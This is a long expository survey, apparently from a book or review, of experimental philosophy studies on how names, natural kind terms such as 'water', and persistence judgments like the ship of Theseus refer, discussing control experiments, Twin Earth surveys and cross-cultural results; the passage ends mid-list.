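For twenty years, experimenters studying names used stories modelled on the Gödel and Jonah cases only with names. Nobody had made the kind of check that researchers make on a blood test when they try it on healthy people as well as patients. They do this because a positive result means little if many healthy people also test positive.

Toorman and Haukioja needed control words that do not work as Kripke said names do. Tool words plausibly apply to things because of what those things are meant to do, and game words because of the rules. For example, a game played with chess pieces under the rules of draughts is draughts. If the stories detect causal-historical reference, participants should give few causal-historical answers when the stories use these words.

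Toorman and Haukioja suspected that the stories might fail this check, for either of two reasons:

- **Repeating the narrator.** The narrator says that Gödel stole the proof. A participant may simply repeat this, without considering whom the name refers to.
- **Using a new description.** After reading about the theft, participants may associate "Gödel" with "the man who stole the proof". This is a version of the New-Meaning objection that Devitt and Porot discussed.

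A control experiment can show that the stories have a problem without identifying it. Toorman and Haukioja say that their results do not confirm either suspicion.

### The magnometer story

One of the control stories copies the story of Tsu Ch'ung Chih that Devitt and Porot used, but is about an instrument called a "magnometer":

| Part of the story | Tsu Ch'ung Chih | Magnometer |
|---|---|---|
| The only thing people in Hong Kong hear | A man with this name first determined the times of the solstices | An instrument with this name measures magnetic fields |
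| The truth | He stole the discovery from an astronomer | These instruments cannot measure magnetic fields, but measure the spectrum of light |
| What nobody notices | The theft | That the instruments lack the function people believe they have |
| Sentence to judge | He was a thief and a liar | A magnometer can be used to measure the spectrum of light |

Toorman and Haukioja count "true" as the causal-historical answer to both sentences. The sentence about magnometers is true if "magnometer" applies to the instruments people have been calling by that name. If the word applies to whatever measures magnetic fields, nothing in the story makes the sentence true.

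The magnometer story does not copy the original exactly. In the original, the astronomer fits the description that people associate with the name, but the magnometer story mentions no instrument that measures magnetic fields, which makes it more like a Jonah case. A participant who assumes that the word must refer to something has only the light-measuring instruments to choose from. But "magnometer" looks very much like "magnetometer", the word for a real instrument that measures magnetic fields, and this may have led some people to answer "false".

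Toorman and Haukioja wrote a tool version and a game version of six questions, which made twelve controls. The six were the Gödel question of Machery and colleagues, a short version of the dog race that Li and colleagues had told to children, and four of Devitt and Porot's true-or-false questions. They kept any flaws in the originals because they were testing the stories. They wrote the new words in lowercase so that nobody would take them for trademarks.

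### Results with British participants

In a first experiment, 105 British participants each answered four of the twelve control questions. The share of causal-historical answers ranged from 57% to 91% across the tool versions and from 52% to 87% across the game versions. Only one of the twelve results differed significantly from the published American result for the corresponding name.

That comparison was weak because the British participants had not answered the questions about names and some of the American samples were small. Toorman and Haukioja therefore recruited another 1,193 British participants and asked each of them a single question, about either a name or a control word. They excluded 150 people who failed an attention check. The percentages of causal-historical answers are below, with the number of participants in brackets.

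| Question | Name | Tool | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, 2004 question | 74% (85) | 49% (80) | 31% (96) |
| Dog race | 75% (90) | 61% (87) | 71% (78) |
| Ambiorix, sentence true on the descriptivist account | 71% (41) | 82% (50) | 76% (46) |
| Ambiorix, sentence true on the causal-historical account | 86% (49) | 96% (46) | 79% (38) |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, sentence true on the descriptivist account | 95% (42) | 67% (42) | 61% (46) |
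| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, sentence true on the causal-historical account | 84% (43) | 69% (42) | 83% (42) |

Ten of the twelve controls drew a majority of causal-historical answers, and three drew more of them than the question about the name did. If Toorman and Haukioja are right about tool and game words, this is a very high rate of false positives.

But the kind of word affected the answers to some questions. People gave significantly more causal-historical answers to the 2004 question when it was about Gödel than when it was about the tool or the game, and most gave the descriptivist answer about the game. Responses to the descriptivist sentence also differed between the name Tsu Ch'ung Chih and both controls. Toorman and Haukioja think accidental features of individual stories may explain such results, and they put more weight on the overall pattern.

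Answers to the 2004 question about a game show some sign of these accidental effects. Although the wording was the same, 54% of answers were causal-historical in the first experiment and only 31% in the second. People in the first experiment had often read other stories beforehand, which may have influenced them.

A figure near 50% is also hard to interpret when there are only two possible answers. The 49% for the tool version of the Gödel question could result from everyone guessing, or from two roughly equal groups confidently giving opposite answers.

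### Correcting for false positives

It might seem possible to subtract the false positives and see what is left. Suppose that a share g of participants give the causal-historical answer whatever the word is, because of some feature of the story. Suppose also that everyone else answers according to how the word refers, and that tool and game words never refer causally. If c is the share of these other participants who use names as the causal-historical account describes, then:

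- share of causal-historical answers for the control word = g
- share of causal-historical answers for the name = g + (1 − g) × c

It follows that c = (name share − control share) / (1 − control share). For the Gödel question, the tool version gives (0.74 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 49%, and the game version gives about 62%. For the descriptivist sentence about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, the two controls give 85% and 87%. They give 36% and 14% for the dog race, and estimates below zero for the descriptivist sentence about Ambiorix.

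Sampling error accounts for some of this spread, since many of the groups had fewer than fifty people. But estimates this far apart suggest that the simple correction does not work. Either the stories mislead people to different degrees with names and with other words, or some tool and game words do refer causally.

Toorman and Haukioja make a rougher calculation. If a control draws two-thirds as many causal-historical answers as the name does, two-thirds of the answers about the name cannot count in favour of the causal-historical account. The remaining answers come from fewer than half of the participants. This is a fair limit on the evidence, but it doesn't mean that most participants are descriptivists, because someone who merely repeats the narrator could use names in either the causal-historical or the descriptive way.

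### Two attempts to rescue the stories

A defender of the stories can reply that the causal-historical account, or part of it, is true of words for tools and games after all. Toorman and Haukioja tested two versions of this reply in a third experiment with 103 British participants.

On one view, a tool word refers to whatever has the same physical make-up as standard examples of the tool. Participants read that magnometers usually contain a magnetic core wrapped in copper coils, and that engineers then build an instrument that measures magnetic fields just as well using helium. On this view, the new instrument would not be a magnometer.

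Toorman and Haukioja asked similar questions about five words from their control stories. Depending on the word, 60% to 98% of participants said that the new tool or game belonged to the kind, so for most of these words make-up mattered less than function or rules. The lowest figure, 60%, was for "magnometer", the word in the story above. It did not differ significantly from an even split, so the reply remains possible for that word.

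In the other version, somebody introduces a tool word with a description, and later speakers pass the word on. The word still refers to whatever fits the original description, even if later speakers believe something else about the tool. This version would explain the answers about magnometers if participants took the narrator to imply that people first used the word for instruments that measure light.

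To test this, Toorman and Haukioja stated explicitly how each word was introduced. In one story, students in Thailand learn that "sheepsy" is a board game in which players try to cover as much of the board as possible with their sheep. But twenty years earlier, people had introduced the word for a game in which players collect as many sheep as they can. When asked what sheepsy is, 66% of participants chose the current description. Across six words, the share was between 64% and 96%.

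These results are weaker evidence against borrowing than Toorman and Haukioja suggest. The sheepsy story doesn't imply that the Thai students are wrong about the game, so a reader could easily conclude that the word has changed its meaning or that two games have the same name. The narrator of the magnometer story, by contrast, says outright that people are mistaken about the instruments.

Toorman and Haukioja anticipated the objection about two games. They reply that they are only spelling out how people must have understood the control stories if borrowing explains their answers, not offering a good test of borrowing. But someone could think that magnometers measure light and that the public is wrong about them, without having any view on what the word meant twenty years ago.

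### Whether tool words can be borrowed

Philosophers dispute the assumption behind the controls. Putnam argued that "pencil" could still refer to pencils even if everyone turned out to be wrong about what they are. Bianchi's *Kind terms and semantic uniformity* defends the principle that words for artefacts and words for natural kinds work the same way. Marconi's *Pencils Have a Point* (2013) argues against extending Putnam's kind of theory to artefact words in general.

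In *Reference borrowing*, Devitt and Porter (2025) accept part of the assumption but reject the conclusion. They distinguish how a word first gets its reference from how later speakers acquire the word. A tool's inventors know what it is for and how it is built, so they can fix the word's reference with a description. But someone who could not describe a sloop can still use "sloop" to refer to sloops, because she got the word from people who know more.

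Devitt and Porter think stories like the Gödel case test only this second step, which they call borrowing. The controls are therefore not false positives, since speakers really do borrow tool words. Their one reservation is that a descriptivist could say people introduced "magnometer" for instruments of a certain physical type before anyone knew what the instruments were for.

Devitt and Porter supported their reply with an experiment on two real words, "fax machine" and "abacus". They recruited 448 participants and analysed the answers of the 349 who passed checks on attention, comprehension and familiarity with the word. In the fax machine story, a student, Taylor, is outraged to hear about a campus poll on removing all the fax machines from the library. Depending on the version, Taylor describes fax machines correctly, admits not knowing what they look like or are for, or describes them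 wrongly, for example as handheld devices with a touchscreen.

Participants then said what Taylor was opposed to removing. Across the two words, 96% said fax machines or abacuses when Taylor's description was correct, 94% when Taylor was ignorant and 75% when Taylor was mistaken. Devitt and Porter attribute the lower figure for the mistaken Taylor to speaker's reference, because some participants explained that Taylor was confusing fax machines with something else. On their interpretation, even people who are badly wrong about a tool can use its name to refer to it.

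The words are real and the story is realistic, which is an advantage over the magnometer case. But Taylor is responding to a proposal about particular machines in a particular library, so a descriptivist could agree that Taylor opposes removing those machines without thinking that Taylor's own use of "fax machine" refers to them. Taylor also ends by saying "I am opposed to the library removing its fax machines", so a participant could choose the expected answer just by repeating this. Devitt and Porter had no control word to show how often people did so.

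Borrowing also doesn't explain the differences between names and control words. If speakers borrow names, tool words and game words in the same way, the 2004 question should get similar answers for all three, but the figures were 74% for names, 49% for tool words and 31% for game words.

Toorman and Haukioja object that if speakers can borrow any word, the stories no longer reveal anything interesting, because they cannot show how a word got its reference in the first place. Devitt and Porter agree that the stories cannot show this. But if borrowing explains the control results, the stories are still evidence against traditional descriptivism, though not evidence that names differ from other words in this respect.

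### Control words in Mandarin

Toorman and Haukioja tested only British participants, so they could not tell whether control words also produce cultural differences. The online project with over 2,000 Mandarin speakers included invented words for tools and games, and it again found the cultural difference on the Gödel story. Its five studies also covered Putnam's Twin Earth story, which produced no consistent difference between Chinese and English-speaking participants, as with the Jonah stories.

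In both populations, answers about the invented tools and games resembled answers about names and natural kinds, so the cultural difference probably does not come from a view Chinese speakers hold about names in particular. A habit of taking the speaker's point of view would fit this result better, because it would affect answers about what John means by a tool word as much as answers about whom he means by "Gödel". But the project compared its Chinese results with figures for English speakers from earlier studies, so differences in sampling or procedure could have affected the comparison.

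### What remains of the earlier evidence

The control results weaken the evidence from Ambiorix the most. People accepted or rejected the sentences about him as the causal-historical view predicts, but they did so about as often when the sentences were about tools and games. Those answers therefore give no reason to think that names refer causally unless words for tools and games do too. The same is nearly true of the dog race, at least among British adults.

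The 2004 question and the descriptivist sentence about Tsu Ch'ung Chih still provide some evidence about names, because the answers changed significantly when the word was changed. For the 2004 question, however, the size of that change depends largely on the unusually high British figure of 74%. The pooled estimate for Western participants was 55%, and a gap between 55% and 49% would be negligible. Only a study that gives both versions to people from the same population can show how large the gap usually is.

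The controls do not directly affect the tests in which people wrote about Tsu Ch'ung Chih in their own words, because Toorman and Haukioja did not copy those tasks. Participants could still have followed the narrator when they called him a thief. The follow-up in which they wrote to an imaginary Hong Konger partly addresses the worry about a new description, but not the one about repetition. An experimenter could check by asking people to write about magnometers in the same way.

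The controls also don't cast doubt on the differences in how people answer between countries and between wordings. Li's finding that Chinese participants answered differently when the speaker was Kermit holds whether or not their answers reveal a theory of names. But the controls do undermine the inference from the percentage of causal-historical answers to the percentage of people who use names causally. They don't test descriptivist answers in the same way, which would require a control using words that everyone agrees refer causally.

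Researchers have begun to build controls into their experiments from the start. *Testing name swapping* (2025) reports an experiment that replaces the Gödel and Jonah stories with a new kind of story, and uses that same kind for names, artefact words and words with fixed definitions.

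## Words for natural kinds and the belief in hidden natures

Kripke and Putnam applied the causal-historical account to natural kind terms as well as names. On their view, "water", "gold" and "tiger" apply to things with a certain underlying nature, whatever speakers believe about them. Psychologists began testing this idea in the 1990s, before the first survey about Gödel. In their studies and later ones, participants as a group usually care both about what a thing is made of and about how it looks or what people do with it, so the results fit neither a purely causal nor a purely descriptive account.

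### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, described a distant planet almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". But the liquid has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviated as XYZ.

Putnam then considered the year 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar1 lives on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and they could have exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Yet Putnam held that Oscar1's word "water" referred to H2O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, while Oscar2's referred to XYZ. If so, what a speaker has in mind doesn't settle what the word refers to. Martí (2023), in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, describes this view, externalism, as the view that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can contribute to what the speaker's words refer to.

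The two accounts give different answers to the question whether XYZ is water, as people on Earth use the word:

- On a descriptive account, something is water if it fits the description people associate with the word, such as "the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills lakes". XYZ fits this description, so it is water.
- On the causal account, people first applied the word to samples around them, and it covers anything with the same underlying nature as those samples. The samples were H2O, so XYZ is not water.

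On the causal account, a name needs only a chain of speakers leading back to its bearer. A kind term must also apply to things other than the samples its first users saw, and it applies to those that have the same underlying nature as the samples. Twin Earth tests the role of this shared nature and hardly tests the chain of speakers.

The test is less decisive with modern participants than it was for the Oscars. Someone who has learned that water is H2O may have made this part of her description, in which case XYZ wouldn't be water on a descriptive account either. The same is true if her description is "whatever has the hidden nature of the liquid in our lakes". Frank Jackson and David Chalmers, among others, have defended descriptive accounts on which "water" refers to H2O. The answer "not water" therefore counts only against descriptions based on appearance, while the answer "water" is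 harder to reconcile with the causal account.

### Believing in a hidden nature

In 1989 the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed psychological essentialism, the hypothesis that people believe the members of a kind share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. A person can believe this without knowing what the nature is. A child who has never heard of genes, for example, may think that something inside tigers makes them tigers.

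Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found signs that preschool children believe in hidden natures. When told about a kangaroo that goats had adopted, the children consistently predicted that it would be good at hopping, not climbing. Frank Keil (1989) told children about doctors who made a raccoon look and smell like a skunk. Younger children tended to say that it had become a skunk, while older ones said that it was still a raccoon. When the doctors turned a coffee pot into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder. Older children thus seem to expect a hidden nature in animals but not in tools.

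Adults don't always reason this way. When college students read about a bird that had come to look like an insect after toxic contamination, most judged that it had become an insect.

Even a firm belief in hidden natures would not show that the causal account is true of kind terms, because what people believe about tigers need not determine how they use the word "tiger". A cook may know that tomatoes are botanically fruit and still call them vegetables. Machery and Seppälä (2011) found that some people agree both that tomatoes are vegetables "in a sense" and that in a sense they are not. Conversely, someone with no view about hidden natures could use "water" as the causal account describes, by deferring to chemists about what is water. Hansen points out that we can't predict survey results from the philosophical claim unless we assume that speakers implicitly accept it and that this affects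 how they talk.

The belief also varies from one kind to another. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Machery and others in ten countries. Participants read one story about lemons that became something like oranges after an explosion, and another about a substance just like water except for its chemical structure. Indians and Indonesians gave more essentialist answers than Americans about the lemons, but fewer about the water. A general cultural tendency to believe in hidden natures would not produce this pattern. Education may be part of the explanation, since more educated participants gave more essentialist answers, especially about the water.

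### How much H2O makes something water

Barbara Malt (1994) asked whether the share of H2O that people believe a liquid contains determines whether they call it water. On average, participants gave higher estimates for liquids called water than for other liquids, but the estimates overlapped. Participants judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%. Their ratings of how typical a liquid was of water depended more on its importance in human life than on its estimated H2O content.

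Barbara Abbott replied that coffee is water too, and that people call it "coffee" because the more specific word is more useful. This explains why nobody asks for water when they want coffee, but not why people deny that such drinks are types of water when asked directly, as participants mostly did when Mazzuca and colleagues repeated Malt's experiments in Italy.

Mazzuca and colleagues compared laypeople with professional chemists. The table shows the average estimates of H2O content, each from 22 or 23 people.

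| Liquids | Laypeople | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Called water | 69% | 96% |
| Not called water | 51% | 68% |

The liquids in the second row contained about 76% H2O on average. Laypeople's estimates were well below this, and they also thought that nearly a third of what they call water was something else. Their poor knowledge makes the test less informative about reference, because on the causal account reference depends on the real composition of the samples, not on speakers' guesses about it. Malt's method can still show that people don't rely on their own beliefs about composition when they decide what to call water.

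Chemists are a better test, since they know the composition. But they too rated a liquid as more typical of water if it was important in human life. Importance accounted for about 65% of the variation in their typicality ratings, and adding estimates of H2O content raised this only to 67%. This may be partly because the chemists estimated that every liquid called water was 85% to 100% H2O, which left little variation in H2O content to predict typicality.

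Chemists and laypeople were equally willing to call such liquids "types of water", but chemists were more likely to accept that the liquids were "only partly water". "Water" refers to the whole liquid in the first phrase and to one ingredient in the second. Both groups also accepted the description "mostly, but not entirely water" about as often for drinks such as tea as for liquids called water. So composition guides how people use the word in some sentences, even though it doesn't determine what they call a whole glass of liquid.

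### Robot cats and judgments people take back

Putnam also imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled from Mars. As Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996) explain, the Kripke–Putnam view implies that "cat" would always have referred to these robots, and that people were wrong to think they were mammals. But if only Tibby is a robot and all the others are mammals, then Tibby isn't a cat, because she lacks the nature that cats share.

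The researchers gave participants both kinds of discovery. In the two experiments in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (1996), 58% and 76% of responses to a robot-cat story matched the essentialist prediction. Some participants also seemed to contradict themselves, giving the same verdict on a sentence saying that Tibby was a cat, though not a mammal, and on one saying that she was not a cat, though she was a robot. In the first experiment 31% did this, and in the second 15% did.

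Braisby and colleagues suggested that these participants were switching between two interpretations of "cat". This is possible, but both sentences joined two clauses with "though", and a participant could have rejected one because the second clause seemed odd to add. Simpler sentences would have better tested whether people really contradict themselves.

In a study by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009), participants read about a substance that looked like a familiar one and that experts believed had the same deep structure. Most judged that it was the same substance. They then learned that the experts had been mistaken, and said whether their earlier judgment had been, strictly speaking, correct.

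This question comes closer to the Oscars' situation than the usual one, because it asks what the word applied to before anyone knew the facts. If appearance had determined the reference, the earlier judgment would have been correct. In the first experiment, 69% of the answers fitted essentialism and 28% did not. The second allowed people to answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no":

| Was it correct to judge that the substances were the same? | Share |
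|---|---|
| No | 48% |
| Yes | 22% |
| On the one hand yes, on the other hand no | 17% |
| Can't say | 12% |

Jylkkä and colleagues took the results as support for externalism, since the most common answer was that the earlier judgment was wrong. Hansen objects that half of the participants in the second experiment gave a different answer. He is right that this is a problem for the claim that deep structure alone determines what people call a substance. The results are still good evidence against the claim that appearance alone determines this, although Sören Häggqvist and Åsa Wikforss argue that the stories steered participants towards essentialist answers.

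Philosophers have interpreted the 17% in opposite ways. Hansen thinks an ambiguity in the word best explains these answers. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, stress how few people chose this option and take this as a sign that most speakers are not aware of two meanings.

### An invented disease

James Genone and Tania Lombrozo (2012) separated descriptions from causal origins more cleanly. They described two speakers who each used "tyleritis", an invented word for a disease, and varied whether the speakers associated the same description with the word and whether their uses of it had the same causal origin. Participants said whether the speakers were thinking about the same disease.

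| Description | Causal origin | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 98% |
| Same | Different | 53% |
| Different | Same | 44% |
| Different | Different | 2% |

The two middle figures could come from two fixed groups of people. Suppose that a share d of participants rely only on the description and the rest rely only on the causal origin. Then:

- share answering "yes" when only the description matches = d
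- share answering "yes" when only the origin matches = 1 − d

The two shares should add up to 100%, and they add up to 97%. But the percentages alone can't rule out that each person sometimes used one criterion and sometimes the other, or that everyone considered both and guessed when they conflicted, because we would expect the same total in either case.

Individual participants' answers can at least rule out the first explanation, that one fixed group of people uses causal information and another uses descriptive information. If that were so, those who said "yes" in one of the conflicting cases would say "no" in the other. Genone and Lombrozo found no such correlation and concluded that most people use both kinds of information. However, they asked about thoughts rather than words, and guessing would also produce no correlation.

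### The catoblepas

In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016) gave participants a story about the catoblepas, a mythical beast with a heavy head and scales on its back. In the story, reports of the beast probably came from encounters with wildebeests. As in a Jonah case, "catoblepas" refers to nothing on a descriptive account and to wildebeests on a causal account.

Participants who had first read a neutral story about the dinosaur triceratops tended to say that catoblepas don't really exist. The tendency was weaker among those whose triceratops story mentioned earlier scientists' many false beliefs about the animal. Nichols and colleagues argue that a kind term sometimes refers causally and sometimes descriptively, depending on the conversation. (They also found that people would agree that catoblepas are wildebeests while denying that catoblepas exist, which raises a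 separate question about how words work in sentences about existence.)

Devitt and Porter hoped that a production test would give clearer results, as it had for names. In their scenario, the early observers were biologists who had seen wildebeests and misdescribed them. They asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. After they discarded 27 unclear responses, 57% of the remaining 53 fitted the causal account, far below the figures for names. So the uncertainty about this word did not come only from asking people to judge someone else's sentence.

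In a second experiment, 89% of one group said it was true that catoblepas were real animals that people in the Middle Ages had falsely described, while 82.5% of another group said it was true that catoblepas did not really exist. Both groups were confident, averaging above 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. When Devitt and Porter showed both statements to another 62 people, half contradicted themselves, nearly always by calling both true.

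If "catoblepas" has two meanings, participants may have chosen whichever one made the sentence true. But people who noticed that a word was ambiguous should have been less confident, and none of the participants' explanations mentioned two meanings. Devitt and Porter concluded that the experiment, like similar earlier ones, was probably faulty because participants had only just seen the word and the story was too strange for them to use it competently.

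This conclusion is reasonable, but some of the contradictions may be less serious than they look. One participant who called both sentences true explained that "the creature as described did not exist", which is like saying that the Jonah of the book never existed. This is consistent with the claim that the biologists saw real animals and misdescribed them.

### In one sense water, in another sense not

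Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, used the Twin Earth story again but offered participants a third answer, that there is a sense in which the liquid is water but ultimately also a sense in which it "is not truly water at all". They also used similar stories about a metal just like gold and animals just like tigers. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks.

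| Story (same appearance, different hidden nature) | Member in one sense, not in another | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer about water, but the stories encouraged people to take appearance seriously. Each ended with scientists reporting that the difference was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification". In a control condition, where the new thing had neither the look nor the hidden nature of the familiar kind, 15% to 25% of participants still chose the two-sense answer. Some people apparently choose this more complicated answer whatever the story says, but the effect of appearance is still large after allowing for them.

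In a second version, 182 participants rated the two halves of this answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When the new thing looked the same, their average rating was 4.73 for the claim that it was in a sense a member, and 4.39 for the claim that it was in a sense not a member. Both averages were slightly but significantly above the midpoint of 4.

Tobia and colleagues connected these answers with research by Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and Newman (2013) on dual character concepts, such as "scientist" and "art", which have both concrete criteria and a value behind them. Someone who runs experiments for a salary but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense but not a true scientist in another. Someone outside the profession who follows the evidence wherever it leads may be a true scientist without meeting the concrete criteria. Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, notes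 that the evaluative reading has its own criteria and does not merely tighten or loosen the concrete ones.

The pattern may be similar for "water", except that the deeper criterion is chemical structure instead of a value. Tobia and colleagues use the comparison to answer the objection that people call the Twin Earth liquid water only loosely, as someone might call a plastic duck a duck. Participants in the 2013 research said that a woman with no real feelings for her children is a mother in one sense but ultimately not a mother. They surely meant that she was literally a mother in the first sense. This doesn't show that "water" works the same way, though, and a defender of the causal account could accept the point about mothers and still hold that the Twin Earth liquid is water only in a loose sense.

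### Scientific and everyday settings

If people have two criteria, the setting might determine which one they use. Tobia and colleagues tested this with another 456 people. Some read that a university had to provide students with gold, tigers or water for a practical science test. Others read that a town required approval to use gold in a housing addition, adopt a pet tiger or fill a home pool with water. Participants were more willing to count the lookalike as a member of the kind in the legal setting than in the scientific one.

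Tobia and colleagues repeated the comparison with genetically modified salmon that differed from ordinary salmon only in their genes and how fast they grew. They tested 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish salmon when the story was about a farmers' market than when it was about a laboratory. The students' answers show that the effect doesn't come only from careless reading.

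The effect was small, however, with the setting accounting for 4% to 7% of the variation in ratings across the three experiments. A legal rule also has a purpose, which people may consider when they decide what it covers. A child can drown in a pool of XYZ as easily as in one of H2O, so someone might count the liquid as water for the town's rule without thinking that the word has a second meaning.

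### Two senses or one graded criterion

A different explanation is that "water" has a single meaning that allows for degrees. In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä report three experiments in which ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. Their judgments also varied in proportion to how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. The researchers conclude that these results are a problem for traditional theories on both sides of the dispute.

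We can put the graded view in a simple formula. Suppose that similarity to familiar samples runs from 0 to 1, and that w is the weight a person gives to appearance:

degree of membership = w × similarity in appearance + (1 − w) × similarity in hidden nature

The Twin Earth liquid scores 1 for appearance and 0 for hidden nature, so its degree of membership is w, the weight given to appearance. Someone who weights the two factors equally will consider it a borderline case. If asked to choose, she might well say that it is water in one sense but not in another, because the other answers are too definite.

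Tobia and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest a test. A man who is 5 feet 11 inches tall is a borderline case of "tall", a word that presumably has only one sense here. If people say that he is really tall in one sense and really not tall in another, then similar answers about water are weak evidence that "water" has two senses. Haukioja, Toorman, Baggio and Jylkkä tested the two-sense claim in a separate 2023 experiment and concluded against it.

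The modest ratings for the two halves of the two-sense answer also fit a graded criterion. If "water" had two clear senses, people should have agreed strongly with both claims, as they would agree that a riverside is a "bank" in one sense and not in another. But average ratings can hide divisions between people. In a study by Corcoran that Tobia and colleagues describe, average agreement that lookalikes belonged to the kind was near the middle of the scale, but individual ratings clustered at two points. This pattern would be expected if some people applied one criterion and others applied another, but not if most people found the cases borderline.

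Both views can explain the influence of the setting. A scientific setting might bring out one of two senses, or it might reduce the weight w that people give to appearance. Tobia and colleagues mention "healthy" as a word that could work in the second way. Orange juice may count as healthy when vitamins matter most and as unhealthy when sugar does, although "healthy" keeps the same meaning.

A shifting weight would also help explain the answers about tyleritis. If each person's weight were fixed, people who favoured the description would say "yes" when only the description matched and "no" when only the causal origin did, and people who favoured the origin would do the opposite. Genone and Lombrozo found no sign of such consistency. A single criterion with weights that change from case to case fits most of these results, but it is hard to refute because almost any answer fits some choice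 of weights. To test it, an experimenter would have to measure a person's weights in one set of cases and use them to predict that person's answers in another.

Devitt and Porter doubt that one theory fits all natural kind terms. They think some are probably descriptive, some causal-historical, some ambiguous and some hybrid. So far there is little direct evidence of such differences among familiar words, and Tobia and colleagues found that changing the appearance had much the same effect for gold, tigers and water. But they tested only those three kinds, and they never described something with the right hidden nature and the wrong appearance. The closest case is Malt's tea, which people don't call water.

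## Judgments about whether a changed object is still the same one

In the Gödel story, the man who took the manuscript is clearly the same person throughout, and participants only have to decide whether the name refers to him or to Schmidt. Other experiments are about persistence, or whether something that exists now is the same thing as something that existed earlier. The usual example is a ship whose original planks have all been replaced through repairs. In most countries, a majority say that it is still the original ship. Whether people care about having the original is a separate question, and the answer depends on the kind of object.

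### Persistence and reference

Suppose John builds a rowboat, names it "Drifter" and repairs it for thirty years, until none of the original planks are left. On the causal-historical account, "Drifter" refers to the boat that John named, but that doesn't settle whether the boat now in the water is the same one. A descriptivist who associates the name with "the first rowboat John built" faces the same question. So two people can agree about how names refer and still disagree about whether the repaired boat is Drifter.

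An experiment can easily conflate the two judgments, because the simplest way to ask whether an object is still the same one is to use its name. A participant who says that the repaired boat "is Drifter" may mean that it is the boat John built, or only that people would still call it that.

### The rowboat story in 22 places

The puzzle of the ship of Theseus goes back to Plutarch. The Athenians kept repairing the ship until they had replaced every plank. Thomas Hobbes gave the puzzle its modern form by imagining that someone had kept the old planks and put them back together in the same order. Each ship then has a claim to be the original, but they cannot both be the original.

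*The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2020) used a story about John's rowboat, Drifter. John replaced the boat's planks and kept the old ones in his shed, then used them to build a second boat from his old plans. Two friends want to borrow Drifter. Suzy thinks Drifter is the repaired boat, because replacing planks is normal maintenance. Andy thinks it is the rebuilt boat, because it has the same planks in the same arrangement. Participants said which friend they agreed with and how certain they were.

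The researchers collected answers from 2,722 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia, nine European countries, Iran, Israel, China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Mongolia, Indonesia and India. They excluded 296 who failed a comprehension question, and 64% of the remaining 2,426 agreed with Suzy. The table shows some of the 25 groups. Several of the percentages were calculated from the published test statistics.

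| Group | Participants | Chose the repaired boat |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 90 | 82% |
| Guangzhou, China | 84 | 79% |
| United States | 110 | 70% |
| Japan | 181 | 70% |
| Hong Kong | 86 | 62% |
| Mongolia | 77 | 50% |
| Bedouin in Israel | 38 | 37% |
| Nasa people in Colombia | 56 | 29% |

In 19 groups, a significant majority chose the repaired boat. Only the Nasa, an indigenous people, significantly favoured the rebuilt one. Rose and colleagues suggest that people in traditional societies pay more attention to what an object is made of, and they cite earlier work in which speakers of Yucatec Maya classified objects by material and English speakers by shape. The suggestion is based on fewer than a hundred Nasa and Bedouin participants, and the Bedouin majority could be due to chance.

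The American and Chinese results are more useful for comparison with the studies of names, and they don't show the difference that often appears with the Gödel story. In the three groups from mainland China, 67%, 74% and 79% chose the repaired boat, compared with 70% of the Americans.

### Do people feel both pulls?

Rose and colleagues argued that the story is a real puzzle, one that inclines readers towards two incompatible answers. In 13 of the 19 groups that favoured the repaired boat, the majority was only 60% to 70%. Average certainty was about 79% whichever boat people chose, so those in the minority were not guessing. Careless reading doesn't seem to explain the split either, since participants with a perfect score on a short test of reflective thinking were more evenly divided (58% chose the repaired boat) than those who got every question wrong (76%). The researchers concluded that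 people use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights.

This is good evidence that people disagree, but not that any one person feels torn. If six people in ten are sure of one answer and four are sure of the other, perhaps nobody is puzzled. Rose and colleagues concede in a footnote that they did not find people who were confident of both answers, but they could hardly have done so, because participants had to choose one boat.

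Later online experiments with British and American participants also let people answer that each boat was Drifter in a sense or, in other versions, that they felt inclined to say so of both. Across five experiments, between 44% and 71% chose an answer of this kind, well above the 15% to 25% who chose a two-sense answer in Tobia and colleagues' control conditions. Many English speakers therefore probably do feel inclined to call each boat Drifter.

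The same participants then had to pick the better candidate. When the friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66% picked the repaired boat. When they wanted it for an exhibition of local builders' first rowboats, the answers split evenly. Each version had only about a hundred participants, but the change makes sense, because people staging an exhibition have more reason to want the original wood than people planning an outing.

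### Whether keeping a name shows belief in sameness

Many psychologists have studied persistence by checking whether people go on using a name. In one experiment, for example, participants read that Jim's brain had gone into a robot, and said whether the robot was "still Jim". Dranseika, Dagys and Berniūnas (2020), in *Proper names, rigidity, and empirical studies on judgments of identity across transformations*, set out the reasoning behind this method. Call the individual before the change *a* and the individual after it *b*:

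- The name refers to *a*.
- The name also refers to *b*.
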